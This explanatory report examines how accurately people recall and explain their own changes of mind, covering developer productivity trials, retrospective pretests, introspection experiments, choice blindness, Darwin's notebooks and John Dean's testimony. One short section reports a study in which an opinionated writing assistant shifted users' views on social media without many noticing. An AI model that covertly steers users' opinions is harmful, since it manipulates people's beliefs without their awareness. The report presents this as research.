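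### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial in early 2025 that recorded how long tasks actually took. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects that they knew well. The trial randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and models that were among the best available at the time.

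Before the trial, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks on which they could use AI actually took 19% *longer*, with a margin of error from about 2% to 39%. Even at the low end of that range, their estimate after the trial was more than 20 percentage points too optimistic.

The developers had to estimate how long a task would have taken without AI, not remember an earlier self. Like the voters whom pollsters asked about a scandal, they were guessing at something that never happened. They had months of tasks done with and without AI to compare, but their estimate barely changed from the one they started with. As in the study-skills course, expecting to do better seems to have influenced their estimate more than the results did. AI may also have made the work feel easier, and they may have assumed that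 less effort meant less time.

The slowdown was measured with the tools and developers of early 2025. METR started a second round in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR considered the estimates unreliable and thought they probably understated the speedup, because some developers no longer wanted to take part if it meant working without AI, and others held back the tasks on which they most wanted to use it. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year earlier.

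A developer who says today that AI makes her faster may therefore well be right. The later results don't make the estimates from the first trial any more accurate, because those estimates were about particular tasks with recorded times.

### When the first rating was the mistake

So far, this report has treated earlier records as the standard for judging memory. The psychologist George Howard thought that memory could be the better standard. In the late 1970s, he and his colleagues evaluated a workshop meant to make US Air Force personnel less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as *more* dogmatic afterwards than before. In interviews, they explained that they hadn't realized at the start how dogmatic they were.

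Howard called this a response shift. The training had changed how people understood the scale, so a 4 before the workshop and a 4 after it meant different things. His remedy was to ask people after the workshop to rate themselves twice, once as they are now and once as they were before it. Psychologists call the second rating a thentest or retrospective pretest.

A manager might rate her listening as 6 out of 10 before a course and 7 afterwards, then say that by her new standard she had been a 4. Comparing the ratings she gave before and after the course shows a gain of 1 point, while the thentest shows a gain of 3. The larger figure may be correct if she has learned what good listening involves, but if she just assumes that courses work, it may be as illusory as the students' progress in the study-skills experiment.

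Conway and Ross asked students to recall the rating they had given, whereas a thentest asks people to judge their old skill again. The manager can remember that she circled a 6 and still think she deserved a 4. If she says that she circled a 4, she is wrong, although a response shift might explain the mistake if she had forgotten her answer and worked it out from her new opinion. A response shift fits the study-skills results poorly in any case, because students who had started lower than they thought, and had since improved, should have had better grades.

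Some objective evidence supports Howard's side. In Howard and Patrick Dailey's 1979 study of training in interviewing, judges rated participants' interviews before and after the training. The gains participants reported by comparing "now" with "then" matched the judges' ratings more closely than did the gains calculated from ordinary before-and-after self-ratings. However, the study tested only how well these measures identified who had gained most, so it doesn't show whether participants accurately reported how much they had gained.

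Other results give less support to replacing the ordinary pretest with the thentest. Hill and Betz used both kinds of rating to evaluate the same programme in *Revisiting the Retrospective Pretest* (2005). The ordinary ratings gave effects similar to those in published trials of that programme. Hill and Betz concluded that retrospective ratings don't remove bias, and recommended them for finding out how much people *feel* they have changed. The agreement with earlier trials supports the ordinary ratings only if those trials measured something other than self-ratings, since a response shift could otherwise have affected all the results.

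The layout of the questionnaire can also change the answer. Nimon, Zigarmi and Allen (2011) found that putting "now" and "then" questions next to each other in a single survey produced the most biased estimates of a programme's effect. People who see the questions together may find it awkward to report no progress. A new standard for judging listening would not explain the effect of layout, because a person would apply the same standard wherever the questions appeared.

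Retrospective ratings can err in either direction. *A comparison of conventional and retrospective measures of change in symptoms* found that patients who had a hernia repaired or their gallbladder removed reported more improvement when they looked back than their ratings from before and after surgery showed. *Quality Assessment and Modulating Factors on Self-Regulatory Behavior in Peer-Assisted Medical Learning* found the opposite in medical training courses. The 335 participants rated themselves as having improved in all 35 skills. For 23 of these skills, their retrospective starting level differed from the recorded one, and in 22 cases it was higher, which made their improvement look smaller.

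The participants' memory of their earlier level may have drifted towards their new, higher one, as people's memories of their past opinions drift towards their current ones. Or they may have discovered that they already knew more than they had feared. A course that exposed their ignorance would not produce that result, nor would a wish to see progress.

### Tests that could settle it

Response shift and the expectation of improvement can produce identical questionnaires. A waiting list doesn't separate them, because only the people who take the course acquire either a new standard or a reason to expect progress. The two explanations do differ in what else should happen to someone like the manager:

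| Test | If her standard changed | If she only expected progress |
|---|---|---|
| Ask which number she circled at the start | She may still remember the 6 | She says a lower number |
| Let judges rate recordings from before and after, without telling them which is which | A clear improvement | Little or none |
| Give a course that promises progress but teaches nothing about listening | Her "then" rating stays at 6 | Her "then" rating drops anyway |
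| Teach people to recognize good listening without letting them practise | Both "now" and "then" ratings drop | Only the "then" rating drops |

The recordings are the best of these tests for skills, provided the judges use the same standard throughout. Judges who rate the first recordings in January and the second ones in June might change their standard in between, so they should rate them all together at the end, in random order. Timed tasks and marked exams can also measure change where they fit the skill. A knowledge test suits a first-aid course, but it would be a poor measure of whether someone has become a better listener.

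Researchers can also try to prevent the shift by describing each point on the scale in concrete terms. "I can usually repeat back what the other person said" leaves less room for a change of standard than "good". In *Back to the future*, a reply to a 2019 article by Todd Little and colleagues on retrospective pretests, Hill still saw a need for a theory of response shift to guide this research. Such a theory would have to predict which courses should change people's standards, and in which direction. Without those predictions, researchers can call any lower "then" rating a response shift after the fact.

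Character is harder to test than skill because there is no exam for traits such as patience. Friends who rated a person years ago can rate her again, and they haven't taken the course that may have changed how she rates herself. But they may also assume that people mellow with age. Researchers can avoid rating scales by counting behaviors, such as how often she interrupts. If she kept a diary, they can also score old entries for the complexity of her reasoning.

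## Explaining why one changed

Recordings could confirm that a manager listens better after a course without showing that the course is the reason. Similarly, the woman in the rent-control example could be right about both her old opinion and her new one but wrong that evidence changed her mind.

In their 1977 review, Nisbett and Wilson accept that people have private knowledge of what they are attending to, feeling and planning, but doubt that people can observe the processes that produce those states. For example, a man can recall his mother's maiden name at once without being able to say how he retrieved it. If he is asked why he likes a friend, he will give plenty of reasons, but Nisbett and Wilson think he finds them by judging what would plausibly make someone like a person, which a stranger could do just as well.

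### A cause that people left out

In one experiment, 81 male students memorized a list of word pairs. Some pairs were meant to influence a later task. For example, "ocean-moon" was supposed to make the students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the eight cues doubled the share of students who gave the intended answer, from 10% to 20%.

The experimenters immediately asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the word pairs, but they almost never mentioned them. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. When asked directly about the word pairs, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers.

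Nisbett and Wilson doubted that even this third had noticed anything. The number of students who reported that a cue had influenced them ranged from 0% to 244% of the estimated number it had influenced. Nobody reported being influenced by some of the effective cues, while far more students reported being influenced by others than probably had been. Nisbett and Wilson also described the experiment to observers, who judged how likely each cue was to affect the answer. The observers' judgements were positively correlated with the students' reports, but both were slightly negatively correlated with the real effects.

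This is good evidence that the students were guessing, but it doesn't show that any particular student was wrong. If cues raise the share of intended answers from 10% to 20%, about half of the students who gave those answers would have given them anyway. A student who denied that "ocean-moon" had made him say "Tide" therefore had about an even chance of being right. The percentages for single cues are also unreliable. If half the students had seen each cue, a ten-point increase would be about four students, and one or two chance answers would change the percentage a lot.

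A second experiment, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, compared participants with observers more fully. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied whether the file described her as attractive and whether it mentioned superb academic credentials, a coffee spill on the interviewer's desk, or a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each factor had affected their ratings. Observers, who never saw the file, guessed how such factors would affect their own judgments.

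| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathetic | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexible | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Intelligent | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The readers were accurate about intelligence, where everyone knows that good credentials should count, but the observers were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a person's explanation shows self-awareness only if it is more accurate than one from someone who knows only the general situation.

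### What the critics said

Each correlation in the table compares averages for just five factors, so a correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.86 to 0.90. The averages also hide differences between readers. If the spilled coffee made some women like the applicant more and others less, its average effect would be near zero, even though each woman might have described her own reaction correctly. Critics soon reanalysed the experiment and concluded that it showed clear evidence of access to mental processes.

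*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) raises the worry that participants were responding to hints about what the experimenters expected, as well as another weakness in the comparison with observers. If a stranger punches a woman, she knows why she dislikes him, even though anyone could guess the reason. So when observers give the same explanation as participants, that doesn't show the participants were guessing too. Agreement is stronger evidence of guessing when both groups are wrong in the same way, as in the word-pair experiment.

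Some causes are also impossible to notice from a single experience. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had played a part. But each shopper saw only one arrangement, so she would have had to guess what she'd have chosen from another, much as poll respondents have to guess what they would have thought without a piece of news. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that the shoppers may have been used to looking around before choosing. A shopper who did that might have been able to describe her steps accurately without realizing that they favoured the last pair.

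Timing also matters. Nisbett and Wilson usually asked their questions within minutes or even seconds, much sooner than the surveys of party loyalty did, but people may forget a passing thought in a few seconds. In the 1980s, K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that psychologists should distinguish between thoughts that people speak aloud during a task and explanations they give afterwards. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 can say "four times 36 is 144, twenty times 36 is 720, so 864" as she works, voicing only what is already in her mind. If someone asks her afterwards why she chose that method, she has to remember what she did and come up with a reason.

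Later tests supported their caution about explanations given afterwards, showing substantial forgetting or invention in every task covered. The researchers also thought that reports made during a task should be checked, not trusted on theoretical grounds alone. Nisbett and Wilson could accept most of this, since they regard the intermediate answers 144 and 720 as results of thinking that people can know about. They also say that their studies don't rule out accurate reports from people who are interrupted during a process or told in advance to pay attention to it.

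To study a change of mind with Ericsson and Simon's method, researchers would ask students to think aloud *while* they read the text on spanking. A student might say that she hadn't known about the flaws in the studies. The recording would show that she had this thought before her rating changed, but not that the thought caused the change.

Wilson himself later accepted that the paper's claims had been too sweeping, according to the Wikipedia article *Introspection illusion*.

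### Defending an answer one never gave

Choice blindness experiments avoid the problem of working out what caused an answer. In the first, published in 2005, people looked at photos of two faces and chose the more attractive one, and the experimenters sometimes handed them the other photo as their choice. Many didn't notice and explained why they had preferred it. Their explanations couldn't have been their reasons for choosing that face, because they hadn't chosen it.

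Strandberg and colleagues used the method with political opinions. Students at a Swedish university used a tablet to rate 12 proposals, such as putting the state in charge of schools, from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). The experimenter then went through four of the answers with each student. The software had secretly moved two of them to the other side of the scale, so a student who had rated a proposal 80 might see a 30. Half the students only had to read out each position, and the other half also had to explain it. All the students could press a button to change any answer that looked wrong.

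Students accepted 52% of the altered answers in the first experiment and 50% in the second, which had 232 participants. Students were more likely to correct an altered answer if they had been more confident, had held a stronger opinion, or did better on a short test of careful reasoning. In the second experiment, students who called themselves politically engaged were no better at spotting the changes.

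The students rated the same proposals again a few minutes later and once more after about a week. The table shows how many points their ratings had moved towards the false answer. These figures are sums of the estimates in the researchers' combined analysis of both experiments.

| | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected it, position only | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Corrected it, explanation group | 3.9 | 1.7 |
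| Accepted it, position only | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Accepted it, explanation group | 30.3 | 20.2 |

A week after accepting a false answer, students took the side opposite their original position in 41% of cases in the first experiment and 47% in the second. For answers the software had not changed, the figures were 12% and 17%.

Students who accepted a false answer already had weaker opinions, so they may have been easier to sway. Comparing all the altered answers with the unaltered ones is fairer, because the software chose at random which to alter. By that comparison, the false feedback shifted ratings by about 12 or 13 points within minutes in both experiments. After a week, the shift was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second. These averages include the half of the altered answers that students corrected, for which ratings hardly changed, so the shift for accepted answers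 must have been about twice as large.

The evidence that *explaining* a false answer strengthens its effect is weaker. Students who had to give reasons also corrected more of the false answers, so those who still accepted them may have been unusually easy to persuade. Across all the altered answers, corrected or not, having to explain added only about 3 points to the initial shift in each experiment, which could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, students who spent longer defending a false answer didn't move further towards it.

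Even so, accepting a false answer shifted students' ratings for at least a week. Some of them may have been trying to repeat what they thought they had said before, though someone who does that for long enough is hard to distinguish from someone who has changed their mind.

An interviewer who asks "You used to support this, so what turned you against it?" supplies both positions and invites a defence of the second. If she is wrong about either, the answer may sound just as sincere. The experimenters didn't test this directly, because they changed the position that students had to defend, not a story about how the students had reached it. Here too, it is safer to record the current opinion before asking why it changed.

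### Help from a slanted writing assistant

AI writing assistants can also lead people to defend a position they didn't choose. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with help from a language model set up to produce arguments for one side. In a survey afterwards, these writers' opinions had shifted towards that side, and many hadn't noticed the model's slant or its influence on them.

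As with the word pairs, an effect on the group doesn't show that each denial was false. Suppose that 50 of 100 people would call social media good after writing alone, and 60 of 100 after writing with a favourable assistant. Only ten more people hold that view because of the assistant, so up to 90 could truthfully say that it hadn't changed their answer. A better test would check whether the writers who report an influence are mostly those the assistant influenced most. Researchers could compare topics on which its suggestions moved opinions a lot with topics on which they barely mattered, and see whether writers report more influence on the first group of topics. Observers who had seen the same suggestions could then guess how much each topic's writers had been swayed.

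### Reasons that don't stay the same

People also change the reasons they give for ordinary choices when asked again. Big Think's *Do We Know Our True Intentions?* describes a study in which nearly 600 undergraduates explained why they had bought, downloaded or copied their most recent album. Most had acquired it within the previous two weeks. They answered the same question about the same album six months to a year later, and only one in five gave consistent reasons. The most common change was adding a new reason.

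People can give different reasons on two occasions and be right both times. Someone might buy an album because she knows the band, a friend recommended it, it was cheap and she had a long train journey ahead. If she mentioned one of these four reasons at random each time, her two answers would match only a quarter of the time, even though both were true. Asking people to rate a fixed list of reasons on both occasions would be a fairer test. The first answer may be less affected by forgetting, but it doesn't prove what caused the purchase either.

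The difference between an inconsistent explanation and a false one can matter a great deal to someone seeking asylum. Hynie, O'Hagan and colleagues (2026), in *"I must have been confused." Thinking about thinking in refugee status decision-making*, cite an earlier study of 89 decisions in which officials had concluded that claimants were lying. The officials often held it against claimants when they couldn't explain their own thinking or explained it differently on different occasions. Most of the album buyers would have failed the same test, though they had little reason to lie.

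Hynie and colleagues reviewed 62 papers containing 108 studies of healthy adults to find out how much self-knowledge officials can reasonably expect. They conclude that people are rarely completely unaware of how they make decisions, but that their understanding can be incomplete, mistaken or hard to put into words. This fits neither the strongest reading of Nisbett and Wilson nor the officials' assumption that honest people can explain themselves.

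It was a scoping review, which maps the research on a question without grading its quality. Some of the studies tested skills other than knowing why one holds an opinion, such as whether students can predict their test scores. The review covered papers only up to about 2022, so it missed some of the best evidence that people can report accurately on their choices.

### Knowing what mattered in a choice

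That evidence comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which measured how well people know which features of an option matter to them. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that varied on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used any of three common shortcuts. The researchers ran this study twice, then a third time with real films, and participants in that version had to watch the trailer for one of their choices. Each version started with 300 people.

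The researchers estimated each person's actual weights from her choices. If she kept accepting a smaller home to avoid traffic, for example, traffic must have mattered more to her than size. They compared these estimates with the weights she had reported. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films.

About half of the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without those participants, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82, and the correlation for films fell only to 0.52. People were less accurate about their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which combination of shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

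Morris and colleagues also compared participants with observers, as Nisbett and Wilson had demanded. Each observer saw all the choices of one participant and tried to work out that person's weights and method, with a bonus for accuracy. The observers' average correlation was lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Participants were also more likely than observers to identify the full method correctly. Observers did no better when they resembled the participant in characteristics such as age and background, which suggests that participants weren't just relying on assumptions common among people like themselves.

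These results surprised people in the field. The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and the average guess was 0.44. Only three guessed 0.80, and nobody guessed higher. But the scientists predicted, on average, that 36% of people would report their method correctly, which was almost exactly right.

Conditions were about as favourable for accurate reports as they could be. Participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. They saw the same nine attributes a hundred times, and each was a sensible reason for wanting a home. Nisbett and Wilson had already predicted that people would be accurate when the real causes are easy to notice and plausible, so the new finding is that participants did better than observers.

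Even that advantage could come from ordinary knowledge about oneself. A woman who has always hated traffic can say it mattered without observing how she made any of the 100 choices. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson proposed controlling for this by asking people for their weights *before* they choose. If those answers predicted the choices as well as the later reports did, there would be no need to assume that people had observed themselves deciding.

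Accuracy also varied widely, from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who described themselves as insightful were no more accurate. The result was much less favourable in Farber (2026), a student thesis in which 471 people made 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes and then ranked the attributes. Only 12.9% gave first place to the attribute that seemed to matter most in their choices, compared with about 11% expected from random guessing. But 27 choices are few for estimating the importance of nine attributes, so the attribute identified from the choices may often have been the wrong one. People may also have ranked the attributes by what they think should matter in food.

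None of this directly tests explanations of *change*. In related experiments on generosity and other social motives, experimenters shifted people's preferences, and people's reports of their motives shifted accurately to match. This shows that people can keep track of what they currently want, but not that they know what made them want it.

### Inference or direct access

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how people arrive at these reports. According to Bem's self-perception theory, people sometimes infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, as an outsider would. The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks people always have to interpret themselves to know what they believe or have decided, using the same ability they use to work out what other people are thinking. But he thinks they have more evidence than an outsider does, including their feelings, mental images and inner speech.

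Direct-access accounts hold that people can detect at least some of their beliefs and desires without interpreting anything. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, for example, propose a mental mechanism that takes a belief such as "it is raining" and produces the belief "I believe that it is raining".

These accounts differ on how well observers should do compared with participants. Bem's theory predicts that a well-informed observer should do as well as the person whenever her inner sense is weak, which fits the word-pair experiment. It doesn't fit the choices of homes and films as well, unless participants had a strong sense of their preferences. Carruthers can explain why participants beat the observers there, because they might remember thinking "too much traffic" and the observers couldn't know that. A direct-access theorist can also explain the result. To test between these two accounts,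 an experimenter would have to give observers a record of those thoughts, perhaps by having participants think aloud. Carruthers would then expect the participants' advantage to shrink or disappear, while a direct-access theorist would expect some of it to remain.

False feedback should also help distinguish the two theories. If people infer their attitudes from evidence, misleading evidence should sometimes lead them to sincerely claim an attitude they don't have, as many of the Swedish students seemed to. A direct-access theorist can reply that the students had to recall an earlier answer, and that memory can fail even when people know what they currently think. The students corrected half the false answers, but this doesn't favor either theory, because they could have noticed the errors by remembering their original answers or by knowing their present views.

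The two sides disagree much less about causes. Nichols and Stich claim that people detect their own mental states directly but explain their own behaviour through ordinary reasoning, which can go wrong. So a person might know directly that she opposes rent control and still have to work out what led her to oppose it.

An extension of the study of homes could test this. Participants would make a round of choices, read one of several randomly assigned articles among other material, and then choose again. Researchers would ask them which of their weights had changed and what had caused the change. Observers who had seen both rounds and all the reading would answer the same questions about the participants. If participants beat the observers on the first question but only matched them on the second, they would know how their preferences had changed but be guessing at the cause.

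## Checking an account against diaries, letters and notebooks

Few people have answered surveys for years about the opinions they care about most, so anyone who wants to check their own account of changing their mind usually has to rely on what they wrote at the time. Historians do this with other people's lives. Charles Darwin is a good example because he filled notebooks while working out his theory of evolution in 1837 and 1838, then explained how he reached it in an autobiography he wrote in 1876.

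In the autobiography, Darwin says that fossils and animals he saw on the voyage of the *Beagle* (1831–36) suggested to him that species change. He opened his first notebook on the subject in July 1837 and "worked on true Baconian principles", collecting facts "without any theory". He soon saw that breeders produce useful animals by selection, but not how selection could work in nature. In October 1838 he "happened to read for amusement" an essay on population by the economist Thomas Malthus. "It at once struck" him that favourable variations would tend to survive and unfavourable ones to die out, and so he had "at last got a theory by which to work".

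### Facts without a theory

Darwin opened *Notebook B* in July 1837 and was theorizing within the first few pages. He reasoned that animals on separate islands "ought to become different" if they stayed apart long enough, and listed Galápagos tortoises and mockingbirds as possible cases. He also considered whether life springs from simple forms, which he called monads, each with a fixed lifespan. All the species descended from one monad should then die out together. They hadn't, so he dropped the idea. Next to this reasoning he wrote "I think" and drew a branching tree of species. The American Museum of Natural History's *I think* dates the drawing to about a month after he opened the notebook.

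Darwin's claim to have had no theory is wrong even if he meant only an explanation of how species become adapted to their surroundings, which is what he says Malthus gave him. He had already been trying out explanations of that kind. *Darwin, Malthus, and Selection* (Herbert, 1971) quotes a note he wrote about six months before he read Malthus: "According to my views, habits give structure". In mid-September 1838, he reminded himself in *Notebook D* that "in my theory" he would have to deal with the separation of the sexes.

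Darwin's claim to have collected facts on a large scale is right. Three days before his notebook entry on Malthus, he wrote down what a young man at a London hairdresser's had told him about breeding dogs.

Darwin was already describing the facts as arranging themselves while he was doing the work. The Darwin Correspondence Project's *Darwin's species notebooks* quotes a letter of 14 September 1838 to the geologist Charles Lyell, in which Darwin says that his notebooks are full of facts "which begin to group themselves clearly under sub-laws". A historian who had only the letter would probably accept the autobiography's account. The notebook is better evidence of how he worked because he wrote it for himself, whereas he wrote the letter to a senior colleague who, as he recalled, never seemed to agree with him about species.

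Darwin could have caught the mistake. According to a note inside the cover of Notebook B, he looked through the notebook again in April 1873, three years before he wrote the autobiography. Rereading a record doesn't correct a memory if the reader isn't checking a particular claim.

### The entry on Malthus

The entry is in Notebook D, under 28 September 1838, so Darwin's "October" was off by a few days or weeks. He wrote that every species must lose about as many members each year as it gains, and compared the pressure to "a hundred thousand wedges" that force adapted structures into gaps in nature by "thrusting out weaker ones". The next day he made notes on the curiosity of monkeys.

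Historians argued for years about Malthus's influence on Darwin without this entry, because Darwin had cut the pages out and nobody published them until 1967. Gavin de Beer, who edited the notebooks, guessed that Darwin had read Malthus after filling Notebook D. He therefore treated a line in that notebook about slightly favoured forms "getting the upper hand" as proof that Darwin had reached natural selection unaided. Other historians had also decided that Malthus taught Darwin little or nothing new. Once the missing pages turned up, the line appeared to have been written after Darwin read Malthus, though Herbert allows that its date is still uncertain.

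Herbert argues that Malthus did supply the idea that species produce a surplus of young. Darwin and Lyell had both assumed that most species produce only about as many young as they need to keep up their numbers. Darwin had already wondered in Notebook B whether only well-adapted varieties are "preserved", but without a surplus he had no reason to think that the others would die.

In a 1974 study of the notebooks, the psychologist Howard Gruber argued that Darwin's thinking changed gradually. He thought Darwin had come close to the idea several times before, and that Darwin didn't seem to have treated the Malthus entry as a great discovery, since he went straight on to write about monkeys. In 1980, David Kohn traced a series of theories that Darwin had tried and abandoned on the way.

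Darwin's notes on monkeys are weak evidence, because he was writing down what the zoologist Andrew Smith had told him, and people make notes on a conversation when they have it, whatever happened the day before. Pages 141 to 146, which come shortly afterwards, are missing. Darwin removed "all useful pages" from his first notebook. If he did the same with this one, the missing pages are the ones most likely to contain ideas he developed from Malthus.

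The entry itself is better evidence for a gradual change. It is about species and structures, and doesn't yet state the argument about favourable variations that Darwin says in his autobiography struck him at once. Elsewhere in the autobiography, he says he had clearly conceived the theory by "about 1839". Most likely, he had a real insight on or near 28 September and then spent months working out what it meant. Gruber and his critics can both accept most of that, and disagree mainly about which part to call the discovery.

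Darwin's claim that he learned about selection from breeders before he read Malthus has weaker support. He told the same story to the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace in a letter of 1859. De Beer relied on that letter, but it shows only that the story stayed the same for 17 years. Herbert finds that the earlier notebooks don't support the claim. Darwin knew that breeders pick which offspring to keep, but he also thought that domestic animals soon stop varying, and two weeks before the Malthus entry he contrasted true species with a "mere monstrosity propagated by art". In her view, the idea of natural selection made the breeders' methods clear to him, which would mean that he later remembered the steps in the order that makes the best argument.

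### The Galápagos and the rest of the account

Darwin wrote in his autobiography that the animals of the Galápagos Islands impressed him "during the voyage", but he didn't claim to have discovered evolution there in 1835, as popular versions of the story have it. His private journal is more exact. De Beer (1960), in *Darwin's Notebooks on Transmutation of Species*, quotes an entry for 1837 in which Darwin wrote that he had been "greatly struck" since about March of that year, five months after he got home. Friends of Darwin's *Darwin's first tentative step, 170 years on* quotes more of the entry, in which Darwin wrote that South American fossils and Galápagos species had struck him.

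In 1982 the historian Frank Sulloway explained why the conviction came so late. Darwin had not labelled most of his finches by island, and he learned how many species he had brought back only when the ornithologist John Gould told him in London in early 1837. During the voyage, though, he had written in his notes that facts like those from the Galápagos might undermine the belief that species are fixed. Darwin was right that the voyage had raised the question, but he seems to have answered it only after he got home.

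Much of Darwin's account is therefore accurate. He was right about opening the notebook in July 1837, the mass of facts and the importance of Malthus, and nearly right about when he read Malthus. He may have copied some of the dates rather than remembered them, since he kept a small diary and quotes from it in the autobiography. Without a diary entry to copy, he could be badly wrong, and he gave the wrong year for his father's death. He was least reliable about his method and the order of his ideas, the things a reader would most like to learn from him.

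### John Dean and the White House tapes

Darwin's notebooks are full of gaps, but in one case there was a nearly complete recording. In June 1973, John Dean, a former lawyer to President Richard Nixon, testified to the US Senate about the attempt to cover up the White House's part in the Watergate burglary. His 245-page opening statement described dozens of meetings. He had no notes or diary, and used newspaper cuttings to work out what he had been doing and when. The senators then found out that Nixon had secretly taped conversations in his office. In *John Dean's Memory*, Neisser (1981) compared the testimony with transcripts of two of those conversations.

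People often sum up the result as "right gist, wrong details", but Neisser found that Dean often had the gist of a conversation wrong too. It helps to separate three levels:

| | 15 September 1972 | 21 March 1973, first hour |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words | Almost none right | One phrase nearly right |
| Gist of the conversation | Mostly wrong | Right |
| What was going on in the White House | Right | Right |

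Dean testified that Nixon began the September meeting by asking him to sit down, praising his work and saying that Robert Haldeman, the president's chief of staff, had kept Nixon informed. None of this is in the transcript of the opening, although Neisser points out that Nixon might have offered the chair with a gesture. Nixon did compliment Dean later, with a striking phrase about Dean putting his fingers in the leaks, but Dean didn't remember it. When a senator pressed him, Dean insisted that he had used the word "contained", which isn't in the transcript.

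Dean remembered the 21 March meeting much better because he had prepared the report he came to deliver, including the warning that there was a cancer close to the presidency. He remembered almost nothing of what followed once Haldeman joined them. He did remember Nixon saying that a million dollars in hush money would be no problem, and could "very vividly recall" Nixon leaning over to Haldeman to say so, but he placed the scene eight days too early.

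Neisser suggests that such vivid scenes often represent something that happened repeatedly, and calls them "repisodic" memories. Nixon had mentioned the million dollars again and again, so Dean was right about Nixon's attitude even though he had the day wrong. Similarly, someone who remembers one dinner where a friend talked her out of supporting rent control may be remembering a year of arguments.

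Dean also misremembered his own change of mind. In September 1972 he had told Nixon that nothing was "going to come crashing down". By the time he testified in June 1973, the cover-up had collapsed, and he said he had warned Nixon that it might. His account had drifted towards his present belief, as the students' accounts did when they recalled their views on spanking. But Dean had more reason to distort the truth, and Neisser doesn't rule out that he did so on purpose.

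Two meetings are a small sample of what Dean described. Neisser guesses that Dean reconstructed more than most people would, because he was ambitious and liked to see himself at the centre of events.

### A procedure for one's own archive

Darwin's vague use of "theory" and Dean's shifting answers suggest how to check one's own account. A person should record what she remembers before reading her diary, because afterward she can no longer find out what she would have said without it.

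1. **Write the account first.** Record the current view, then the story of how it changed, and date the page. Hearing their old answer seemed to make students report less change, and the diary could do the same.
2. **Split it into claims about date, direction, size and cause.** "I was a keen supporter until about 2016, when a report changed my mind" contains at least one of each.
3. **Decide what would count against each claim.** Had Darwin first written down what he meant by a theory, he couldn't have saved his claim by changing the meaning afterwards. A claim that no possible passage could contradict should go down as untested straight away.
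4. **Collect every relevant dated passage.** Choose the search terms in advance, including words the writer no longer uses, and read some randomly chosen entries in full to see what the searches missed.
5. **Have someone else score the passages with the dates hidden.** The scorer should see them in random order and shouldn't have read the account. Remove names, jobs and events that give away the year.
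6. **Mark each claim as confirmed, contradicted or untested.**

For the fifth step, the woman in the rent-control example could give a friend four passages from her student emails and four from things she has written this year, and ask the friend to rate from 1 to 9 how strongly each one suggests that rent control does more harm than good. If the early passages score 2, 3, 1 and 2, and the recent ones 6, 5, 7 and 6, the averages are 2 and 6. If she wrote in her account that she used to be unsure, which is a 5, her recall shift is 0.75, as before. The friend needs to rate the recent passages too, so that the same person judges both her earlier and current views. Using several passages from each period makes it less likely that one bad-tempered email determines the result.

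Suppose her whole account contains 12 claims and the archive gives these results:

| Kind of claim | Confirmed | Contradicted | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Direction | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Size | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cause | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The records contradict her claim that she used to be unsure, which affects how much her view changed. They also contradict her claim that the report changed her mind, since she read it three months after writing a letter against rent control. She credits new friends, a quarrel with her brother and the purchase of her flat as well. Her diary mentions all three, but it can't show that they caused the change.

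Her score is 5 of 8, or 63%, because only eight of her 12 claims could be checked against the diary. Dividing by 12 would give 42%, but it would count the four untested claims as mistakes. By that method, a person who had kept no diary would score zero, however good her memory. The 63% should still be reported with a range for the whole account. If all four untested claims are false, she is right about 5 of 12, and if all four are true, she is right about 9 of 12, so her overall accuracy is between 42% and 75%.

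She was right in four of the five claims about dates and directions that she could test, but in only one of the three about sizes and causes. The eight claims are also not independent, because they come from one story and a single wrong year can make several of them wrong.

People will be most tempted to cheat when they score causes. If her diary named the friends and the flat as reasons at the time, the entries would confirm only what she believed her reasons were. She might still want to mark both causes as confirmed, which would raise her score to 7 of 10.

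### What the archive leaves out

People write down some thoughts more often than others. Darwin made it a rule to note at once any fact or thought that went against his results, because he had found that such facts were "far more apt to escape from the memory" than favourable ones. Few diarists follow such a rule. Someone who writes mainly when she is upset will later have a diary that makes her seem unhappier than she was, and someone who writes for a reader may leave out her doubts.

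Many thoughts are never written down. Darwin remembered that, when he was reluctant to give up Christianity, he had often daydreamed about the discovery of ancient letters that would confirm the Gospels. People don't usually record their daydreams, so a historian who found no mention of these in Darwin's papers would have no reason to disbelieve him.

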